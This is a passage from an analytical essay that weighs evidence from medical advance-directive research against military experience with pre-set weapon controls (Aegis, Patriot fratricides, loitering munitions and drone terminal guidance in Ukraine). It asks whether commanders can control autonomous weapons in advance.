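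The extra help made no clear difference. In the group that received it, 40 per cent of patients discussed their preferences about CPR, compared with 37 per cent in the other group. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier or more often (the adjusted ratio was 1.02, where 1 means no difference). Patients in both groups spent about as long in intensive care and were in about as much pain. Doctors' knowledge of who wanted to avoid CPR came closest to a clear improvement, with a ratio of 1.22, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.49, so the true effect could have been anything from nothing to a useful improvement.

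This is a reason to doubt that better preparation will lead to better directives. SUPPORT gave doctors good forecasts and a specialist to keep the conversation going, which is roughly what Devitt wants to give commanders.

Critics offered many explanations for the failure. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted them into 11 categories and examined ten, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the approach was too polite, and that it started too late in each patient's illness. They concluded that none of the ten could account for the result, though several of the researchers had worked on the trial and so had some reason to defend how it was run. They left the eleventh explanation, that improving individual decisions was the wrong way to improve dying patients' care, to a companion paper.

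### A small trial that worked

Detering, Hancock and colleagues, in *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (2010), got a very different result in Melbourne. They randomised 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over, all competent to make decisions, to ordinary care with or without coached planning. A trained nurse or other health worker helped each patient in the planning group think about their goals and values, choose a surrogate and record their wishes. The discussions took a median of 60 minutes, over one to three meetings, and families attended 72 per cent of them.

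Over the next six months 56 of the patients died, and the researchers checked whether doctors had known and followed what each one wanted:

| Patients who died | Coached planning | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes known and followed | 25 | 8 |
| Wishes known but not followed | 1 | 2 |
| Wishes unknown | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 29 | 27 |

Doctors knew and followed patients' wishes in 86 per cent of cases with coaching and 30 per cent without. Nearly all of the gain came from doctors finding out what patients wanted. When doctors knew, they usually followed those wishes in both groups, in 25 of 26 cases with coaching and 8 of 10 without.

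Detering and colleagues credit their result to five things: trained facilitators, discussions centred on the patient, the family's involvement, documents filed where doctors would see them, and education for the doctors. They argue that SUPPORT lacked four of these, and in particular that nobody there made sure the treating doctor knew about the plan when the time came to decide. This is plausible, but it is only one team's explanation of why another team's study failed, and their own trial recorded just 56 deaths at one hospital, a small number compared with SUPPORT. Two of the researchers judged whether doctors had complied, and both worked for the planning programme they were testing.

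The plans themselves were less encouraging, because most still depended on somebody's judgement at the bedside. Of the 70 patients who completed a formal plan, 29 refused life-prolonging treatment, 27 wanted it only if the doctor expected a good outcome, and 14 left the decision to a doctor or surrogate. The last two groups, 41 patients or 59 per cent, did not try to settle the question in advance, although they had expert help and were deciding about their own bodies.

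Planning also seems to have changed what people asked for. Before the coaching, 114 of the 154 patients in that group said they would want life-prolonging treatment, but none of the 70 formal plans requested it unconditionally. The comparison is rough because the earlier question apparently did not offer a conditional answer. Still, it suggests that a first answer to a hypothetical question can be a poor guide to what someone wants after an hour's thought.

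### Predicting what another person would choose

When a directive does not cover the case, doctors usually turn to a surrogate. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which researchers described a hypothetical situation to a patient, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked which treatments the patient would want. They then asked the surrogate to predict the patient's answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing between two options would be right about half the time.

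Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Accuracy was lower for scenarios further from the patient's present life. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the same review found 79 per cent accuracy for patients' current health and 58 per cent for dementia.

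Studies disagree about whether prior discussion helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71 per cent, and included a small 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with much better predictions. But *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, discussion makes surrogates more confident but no more accurate. Spending a fortnight in simulation with a commander could have the same effect on the commander's staff.

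Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, then tried replacing the surrogate with a rule. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. They based it on surveys of the American public, so it used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent.

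These scenarios were easier than the full set, and many described the patient's chances only in words, which the researchers had to sort into good and bad prospects before applying the rule. The result is still good evidence that a crude rule fixed in advance can match a relative's guess, but it doesn't show that either is good enough, since both were wrong more than a fifth of the time. All of these studies also compare a prediction with what a healthy or at least competent person says about an imagined future, and nobody can ask a patient in a coma whether the prediction was right.

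### How long a decision stays true

A directive is useful only if the person who wrote it would still agree with it when somebody acts on it. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) is fairly reassuring on this point. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among healthy older people, and more stable among people who had done some advance planning than among those who had not. Wishes to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one.

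*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients, and in ten of them at least half the patients changed their minds. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the illness seemed to cause this. The review found no clear evidence that advance planning made patients' wishes more stable.

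The two reviews conflict less than they first appear to. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed an answer at least once, and used the highest figure where a study gave several. Asking more often gives more chances to catch a change, and the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Some of this could be noise. If people gave a different answer one time in ten for no good reason, 10 per cent would appear to have changed after one repeat and 47 per cent after six (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). But a study that asks only twice will miss people who change their minds and change back, and a patient who loses consciousness before changing back gets the wrong treatment.

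Murali and colleagues found no sign that broad goals are more stable than specific treatment choices. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* suggests that stability may depend on the goal. Among frail older people questioned over 24 weeks, the importance of extending life stayed stable for 61 per cent, while five other goals, such as being comfortable and remaining independent, stayed stable for 80 per cent or more. The least stable goal was therefore the one that matters most to a decision about life support. However, only 54 to 63 people answered each question often enough to be included.

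### Whether to give up on planning

By 2020 some of the field's leading figures had lost patience with advance directives. In the editorial *Advance Directives/Care Planning: Clear, Simple, and Wrong*, Morrison complained that the evidence was still discouraging 30 years after an American law began promoting them. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) argued this at more length in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*. They cited a 2018 review of 80 systematic reviews, covering some 1,600 original articles, which found no evidence that planning influenced medical decisions at the end of life or made patients more likely to get the care they wanted.

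In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues shared Morrison's disappointment with the state of the science but argued that his conclusion did not follow. In their view, planning is complicated and its value still unclear, but that is no reason to call it wrong. The Melbourne trial gives them some support, since it suggests that how people plan, and what happens to the plan afterwards, makes a large difference. A review that pools careful programmes with hurried form-filling could easily miss this.

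Critics and defenders, including Morrison and Hickman, later wrote *Caught in a Loop with Advance Care Planning and Advance Directives* together (Periyakoil, von Gunten and colleagues, 2022). They accept that three decades of research have not shown that completing the documents gets patients the care they want, but allow that planning may have other benefits, such as less grief for surrogates.

The critics would instead prepare someone to decide when the time comes. In I.M. Matters' *Rethinking advance care planning* (2022), Diane Meier recommends concentrating on seriously ill patients and asking them to choose a surrogate. Murali and colleagues likewise want planning to prepare patients and families for decisions in the moment. Surrogates predict patients' wishes badly, but the argument for them is that they are present when the decision is made. Unlike a document, a surrogate at the bedside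 can consider the actual diagnosis and ask the doctor questions.

The doctors who know most about advance directives increasingly recommend relying less on the document and more on a person who is present. An armed force cannot follow this advice with a weapon that is out of contact, and Devitt's proposal is meant for missions where no such person is available.

### What would go wrong again with a weapon

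The most common failure in Melbourne's ordinary-care group was that nobody knew the patient's wishes when they were needed. A machine is least likely to repeat this failure, because a munition carries its directive on board and needs no reminder. Staff could still load an outdated version, but software checks can catch that mistake. A superior could also approve the mission from a summary that omits the important clause, which good staff work can catch.

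Changes of mind should also be less of a problem for commanders than for patients. Patients change their minds partly because of projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will survive changes in health and mood. A commander will not change that much in a few days. But commanders, like everyone, do give inconsistent answers. Planners could easily measure this by showing a commander the same 40 simulated encounters on Monday and again on Wednesday, in a different order. If the commander reverses six of the 40 decisions with no new information, the directive should not allow an attack in cases like those six.

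The commander has to predict what will happen in the valley as well as their own values. Doctors have treated thousands of people with the same disease and can state the odds of most outcomes. Advance medical planning still often goes wrong despite that experience, so planning against an enemy probably won't do better.

Vagueness would do more harm in a weapon's directive than in a patient's. When a patient writes that she wants treatment if the doctor expects a good outcome, the instruction works because a doctor will read it. For a weapon, the planners must either find a measurable substitute for the doctor's judgement or exclude the case from the conditions for attack. Going by the Melbourne figures, people given a free choice would leave more than half of the hard decisions open. A directive that left as many cases open would often order the weapon to hold fire.

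Auriemma and colleagues' finding about refusals also supports the same conclusion. If people are more consistent about what they do not want than about what they do, a commander is most likely to stand by the prohibitions in a directive later. This fits the philosophical case for binding oneself to restraint but not to killing. The support is modest, because refusing a ventilator is very different from forbidding a strike.

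### Triage with a machine that has learned your values

The experiments most like an advance directive come from triage, where doctors decide who gets scarce treatment first. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had health professionals perform simulated triage with an artificial agent. The participants had too little time and too few resources to follow every medical guideline, so some choices were moral. The researchers compared three ways of sharing the work, which gave the agent different amounts of autonomy. In one, the agent acted on moral values it had elicited from the participant earlier, which is very like a small directive.

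The participants found the task believable. They felt in control of whether the team behaved morally when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. The machine could explain its reasoning. Participants made little use of the explanations during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the machine too much, but afterwards they called them useful.

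This exploratory study mainly measured how participants experienced their control, which can differ from the control they actually had. It doesn't show that decisions based on earlier values were any worse. But the effect of delay is worrying for directives, because a commander whose weapon is out of contact may not learn what it did until days later. If delay makes officers feel less responsible, they may take less care over what they sign, even when the law is clear about who is responsible.

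The unused explanations also resemble the forecasts in SUPPORT, where doctors received careful predictions and carried on much as before. Giving the person in charge information is easy to arrange and record, but neither study suggests that it is enough to change what people do.

### In the Moment

In 2022 DARPA, the agency behind the ASIMOV programme, announced a programme called In the Moment. It concerns decisions on which experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, such as whom to treat first after an attack with many casualties. Researchers present people with difficult scenarios, infer from their choices how they weigh certain attributes, and build algorithms that match a particular person's profile. One doctor might always treat the most badly injured first, while another might give some weight to who caused the accident.

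DARPA plans to test success by showing triage professionals the decisions of several decision-makers, without telling them which are human, which are algorithms matched to a person, and which are ordinary algorithms. The professionals then say which decision-makers they would be willing to delegate to.

As part of this work, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. The scenarios covered six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (the idea that people's past conduct affects what they are owed). The researchers instructed open language models such as Mistral and Llama 2 to decide as someone with a given attribute would, and found that the instructions could shift the models' choices to match. The models were small by current standards, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that a written profile can steer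 a machine's moral choices.

A matched algorithm is a surrogate and has a surrogate's weakness, because its makers learn a person's values from hypothetical cases and then apply them to a case that the person has not seen. With more data and no wishes of its own, it might well do better than a spouse, who was right 68 per cent of the time. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using algorithms to predict what patients would want, but they thought surrogates should decide how to use the predictions. A commander cannot make that decision while a weapon is out of contact.

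Willingness to delegate is also a poor goal if the concern is control, because people may delegate to a system that shares their prejudices as well as to one that is reliable. A weapon that imitated a reckless commander would score well on matching and kill more civilians than one that didn't. Triage is also an easier setting than combat, because everyone in it is trying to save lives. For a weapon, the law would have to set the outer limits before anyone's personal profile was applied.

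### Approving a plan that a machine has written

Directives contain many options and conditions, so staff will be tempted to let software draft them. The commander then only approves the draft, and much depends on whether people properly examine what a machine proposes. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept such proposals without enough checking. Patriot missile crews are the usual military example.

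Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has just taken a short course on autonomous systems might therefore be more prone to automation bias than one who has taken none, although the participants were members of the public and the experiment did not vary their knowledge of AI.

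*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged whether briefly shown images represented enemies or civilians and then decided whether to kill. A robot gave its opinion, but it disagreed with participants at random. They still reversed their decision in most cases when it disagreed, which made them much less accurate.

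Neither experiment used serving officers, and both tested advice that people received on the spot. A commander reviewing a draft directive in advance has time to think, which should help, but also has more to read and no image to compare it with. A simple experiment could measure how many errors officers catch. Experimenters could plant ten known errors in a 60-page draft, such as a search area that includes a village or a time limit that triggers an attack when it expires, and count how many each officer finds. They could tell half the officers that software wrote the draft and half that a colleague did. Armed forces could run this test in a week, and it would show whether an officer's signature on a machine-drafted directive is good evidence that the officer has caught its errors.

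### An experiment that could settle more

A decisive experiment would compare control in advance with the live supervision it is meant to replace. Experimenters would randomly assign serving officers with real targeting experience to command a simulated weapon under one of three conditions. Some would prepare a directive using the full planning process and then have no contact with the weapon. Others would fill in a short standard form and then also have no contact. The rest would supervise the weapon live, with a real operator's workload, fatigue and unreliable link.

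A separate team would write the events of each mission and keep them from the planners. Some should be events any sensible planner would think of, such as a clinic near the target, and others should be easy to overlook, like the crowded deck. An opposing team should also read a few earlier directives before choosing its tactics, because a real enemy will learn from experience.

The main measures would be wrongful strikes and lawful targets missed. Counting only wrongful strikes would favour a weapon that never fires. After each mission, the experimenters would show the officer everything that happened and ask whether the weapon did what the officer would have wanted. Since people tend to defend their own decisions, a panel that did not know which condition the mission belonged to should also judge it. Running each directive a second time with perfect sensors would distinguish errors caused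 by the instructions from errors in recognition.

The experiment would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful strikes from 10 per cent of missions to 5, researchers need about 430 missions in each condition, and for a fall from 2 per cent to 1 they need about 2,300. The study would need a few hundred officers as well as computer time, because missions run under one officer's directive would all share the same oversights. This scale is not unreasonable, since SUPPORT enrolled 4,804 patients to test a change in how doctors talk to people.

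Supporters and critics should agree beforehand on what results would change their minds. If full directives did about as well as live supervision on events that planners had not foreseen, the main objection to prior control would be much weaker. If they did well only on foreseen events, armed forces would have good reason to confine such weapons to places where very little can happen. If the full planning process did no better than the short form, which the SUPPORT results suggest is possible, the extra weeks of preparation would give people in the valley no added protection.

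## What fielded weapons show about settings made in advance

Nobody has run such an experiment, but armed forces have for decades used weapons that act on settings people made in advance. The fullest public record comes from systems that defend ships and troops against missiles. These systems have fired often, and when they hit friendly aircraft, governments investigated and published some of their findings.

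### Doctrine statements on Aegis warships

Aegis is the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends many American warships. Its crew can enter "doctrine statements", rules that set in advance how it will react to threats. Each rule pairs a reaction with conditions, which might concern an object's speed, altitude, distance and heading, and whether it answers an electronic identity check. The reaction may be an on-screen alert or a missile launch. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification, describes such a function in general terms, as a way for people to adjust a combat system's automated reactions by hand.

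Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explains in *Army of None* (2018) how much control a ship's crew can hand over to Aegis. In most modes, someone must act before a missile leaves the ship. In "Auto-Special" mode, Aegis fires at anything that meets the conditions of an active statement unless someone stops it. Officers prepare these statements in advance and the captain approves them. Switching on Auto-Special is a separate decision.

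Suppose a captain approves automatic fire at any object that is within 20 kilometres, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, heading for the ship and not answering the ship's identification signal. Such an object could reach the ship in less than 80 seconds. Airliners in normal flight are too high to match, but a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder would match. The captain therefore needs to know which aircraft are due back before activating the statement.

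This is the closest thing in service to Devitt's directive, because a named officer sets the conditions for lethal force before any target appears. But the captain is on board and can switch the mode off. The captain also has the help of an air-defence team, which *AEGIS CIC Air Defense Simulation Thesis* lists as 11 people on a cruiser that protects a whole group of ships. The risk to bystanders is also relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles and torpedoes, according to *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy.

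Accidents can happen even when the risk is low. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The frigate *Jarrett* had set its Phalanx gun to engage automatically, and the gun fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*, though nobody died. The settings described an incoming threat well enough but did not account for a friendly ship in the line of fire.

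These weapons have also had successes. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer *Gravely* shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship, according to American officials. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers a mile in six or seven seconds, which leaves very little time for anyone to approve the shot.

### When the captain decides and the inputs are wrong

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American fighter jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first missile hit a jet after its aircrew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

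The captain of the USS *Gettysburg* decided to shoot, so the downing of the Navy F/A-18 was not a failure of automatic fire. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives details that bear directly on settings made in advance. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft and waits for a coded reply, kept failing, and the people on watch didn't know it was out of action. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had also been dropping out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead also had faults. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew took no part in planning that day's air mission.

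Investigators still held the captain responsible because the decision was wrong given all the information available to him. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning roughly that nobody challenged the captain's mistake strongly enough.

A doctrine statement would probably not have done better if one of its conditions was that the aircraft gave no friendly reply, because the ship's own broken equipment meant every friendly jet would have met that condition. A safer statement would permit automatic fire only if the IFF equipment had passed a test within, say, the last ten minutes. According to the War Zone, the Navy found the IFF problem across its surface fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. CNA (2017) had warned that poor connections between American systems raise the risk of friendly fire, and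 that autonomous systems could make this worse.

People can also misread good information. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. Here, a rule that checked the aircraft's altitude might have been safer than the crew.

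### How Patriot came to have an automatic mode

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of the system by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on it, on and off, since the late 1970s.

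One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high degree of automation made sense for Safeguard, because the alternative was a nuclear strike and there was little else in the sky to hit. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is far more likely to misidentify a target. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

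When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. Crews used it anyway in 1991 against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley says the Army came home confident and began to rely on the mode. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on the warning, and it cut crews' training and experience in those years. Meanwhile, the Pentagon spent $3 billion on Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

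The original guidance was a form of prior control, and it was sound. It failed because one successful war persuaded people to ignore it.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the accident that followed.

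An American Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, but the target was a Tornado aircraft, and both of its crew were killed.

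The inquiry found several contributing causes, and people had settled or overlooked nearly all of them before the Tornado appeared on the screen:

| Contributing cause | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it | Programmers had based it on missiles from all over the world, not on the ones Iraq was known to have |
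| The rules of engagement did not stop crews from firing at a misidentified friendly aircraft | The self-defence rules for such missiles |
| The crew fired early | Training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system |
| The crew had no wide picture of the airspace | Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The battery could not use one of the two IFF codes | Nobody had loaded it, perhaps because the battery had no direct link to headquarters |
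| The Tornado's route took it within reach of the battery | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions |
| The Tornado did not answer the other IFF code | Probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show |

The target profile described the missile too broadly, and an advance directive could go wrong in the same way. The profile was probably good at identifying real anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had narrowed it to the threat from this enemy or checked whether the flight path of a friendly jet coming in to land would match it.

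In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) treats the battery as semi-autonomous at that moment because an operator had to approve the shot. That approval was a weak safeguard, since almost everything the crew knew came from the system they were supposed to be checking. The inquiry believed that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved two lives, though it might have killed a crew facing a real missile.

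The inquiry also uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it had no people in control. It describes the crew as fully trained, but for generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. FlightGlobal cites a separate American report that calls the crew newly trained, and both descriptions could be true.

The policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) recommends that Congress require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The Tornado case suggests that such a law would have to specify what the person must know, because requiring only that someone approve the shot would not have changed the outcome.

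### An order that had changed its meaning

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, a Patriot unit falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a supposed missile on the screen, so making a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 fighter.

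Nobody had chosen the fighter as a target. According to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, and the fighter happened to be there. But Scharre says the reason is still unclear.

The standby rule was a sensible precaution against accidents like the first, but it helped cause the second. The rule had changed the effect of a familiar order, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Anyone who adds a safeguard to a directive should therefore check how it changes the effect of every existing command.

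An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The case looks much like Elish's moral crumple zone, since the officer took the blame for a situation that the standby rule, the automatic mode and a false radar report had created together.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

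### Two ways to count the same mistakes

Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by the Pentagon's scientific advisers of a longer classified report, gives a total against which Patriot's successes can be measured, which is rare in this field. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The advisers counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no deaths or damage.

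Counting the two friendly aircraft it shot down, Patriot made 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them killed allies. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Both figures are right because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of wrong engagements. The same happened with innocent ships in the earlier example of a recogniser in a busy sea.

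The advisers concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. MIT Technology Review points out that radar planes tracking the friendly aircraft could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes.

The 18 per cent also leaves out a third incident. According to Scharre, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 a day after the loss of the Tornado, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, but the incident shows that pilots can attack a weapon on their own side if they fear it.

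### What changed afterwards

The British inquiry led to recommendations that pilots check their IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted repairs to the IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, noted in 2005 that realistic tests of a Patriot battalion need simulators that can present representative numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

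Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems. Hawley disagreed a year later. He credited the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong, adding oversight of decisions to fire, and teaching crews how to question an identification. But he wrote that training was not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. He also reported that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's account deserves more weight because he had been closer to the system for longer, though he also had an interest in defending his 1992 warning.

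His broader conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. This weakens the case for live supervision but doesn't show that armed forces can do without it. Scharre observes that the crews soon regained control and stopped the problem from spreading. A fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles. When operators can't communicate with a weapon, a limit on the number of engagements partly replaces this supervision by capping the damage from an unforeseen error.

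### Weapons released to find a target

Attackers have used homing weapons since the Second World War. CNAS traces the American ones back to the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped into the sea and that steered towards the sound of a submarine. The aircrew usually had good reason to think a particular submarine was there. A few later weapons could search for a target over a much larger area or for much longer:

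| Weapon | What people fix before release | What they can do afterwards | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition | The search area and the types of radar signal to attack | Very little in its autonomous mode | Several countries have bought it, but confirmed strikes are few |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an American cruise missile of the 1980s | The route and the pattern in which it searches for a ship | Nothing | The US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s, with no known use in combat |
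| Captor, an American mine that contains a torpedo | Its position and the sounds that set it off | Warn their own submarines to stay away | No known use in war |

Mind Matters (2023), a technology site, presents Harpy as a model of safe design because it has one narrow job, to follow a radar's beam back to the radar and destroy it. This is partly right, but the signal does not show whether a clinic is next to the radar, so planners have to protect people nearby through their choice of area.

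Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, later produced a related munition, Harop, with a camera and a link through which an operator can choose a target or break off an attack. Moral concerns may have had little to do with the change, since it also addressed a military weakness. A radar crew can defeat Harpy by switching off the radar, but an operator with a camera can still find it. In this case, adding an operator made the weapon more effective and also let a person stop an attack after launch.

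The anti-ship Tomahawk shows how a commander's doubts can keep a weapon out of use. It could fly more than 400 kilometres and then search for a Soviet warship, but by the time it arrived, the warship might have moved and a merchant ship might have taken its place. According to Scharre's book, officers were wary of firing a costly missile that might not find its target. Their worry was practical rather than moral, but it is also a reason to shorten the time between the last reliable sighting and the strike.

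Of these weapons, the Captor mine can have the longest delay between being set and attacking. It is a capsule anchored in deep water that releases a torpedo when it detects the sound of a submarine, possibly months after a crew laid it. It ignores surface ships, which protects nearly all civilians at sea. Like a land mine, Captor counts as an autonomous weapon, but the Department of Defense directive on autonomy excludes mines from its scope. How a weapon is classified can therefore determine which rules its users must follow, even when it chooses targets in the same way as a weapon classified differently.

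### Ukraine and the last few hundred metres

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link. The link often fails just before impact because of jamming or because the drone drops behind trees or buildings. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official argues that the war has shown the need for weapons with artificial intelligence because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

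The most common answer is terminal guidance. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it, and software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. A person has picked the particular target, as with older weapons. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of Javelin, an American anti-tank missile widely used in Ukraine, which needs no further guidance from the soldier after launch.

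For such a drone, control set in advance has to hold for only seconds. At 30 metres a second, the final 500 metres take about 17 seconds. In that time a crew could climb out with their hands up, and the pilot could not stop the drone if the link had been lost. The tracker could also slip from the marked vehicle to a similar one beside it. These risks are much smaller than those of a munition that searches a valley for hours.

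There is good evidence that both armies use this kind of guidance. Investigators have found the computers in wreckage, and companies sell the modules openly. In July 2025, for example, the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. It is harder to establish how well this guidance works. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The gain is plausible, but no public trial shows how many drones flew, what they faced or how many hit the wrong thing.

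The evidence is much weaker for drones that find their own targets:

- In 2023 the makers of Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told *New Scientist* that it had attacked Russian targets without human oversight on a small scale. Nobody has independently confirmed this.
- In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The service had examined captured parts, but it was describing an enemy's weapon.
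- In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person, and the maker denied that its drones select targets on their own.

A drone's wreckage can show that it had a camera and a powerful processor, but not whether a pilot marked the target before the link failed. Settling that would take the drone's log or the pilot's testimony. Manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate autonomy to investors and to play it down when journalists ask about civilian deaths.

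Armies can sometimes keep live control of a weapon despite jamming. Since 2024, both sides have flown drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them and receive commands through it, so radio jamming cannot cut the link. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. But where a fibre-optic drone would work, a commander can't easily claim that losing contact was unavoidable.

### Permission to kill up to a number

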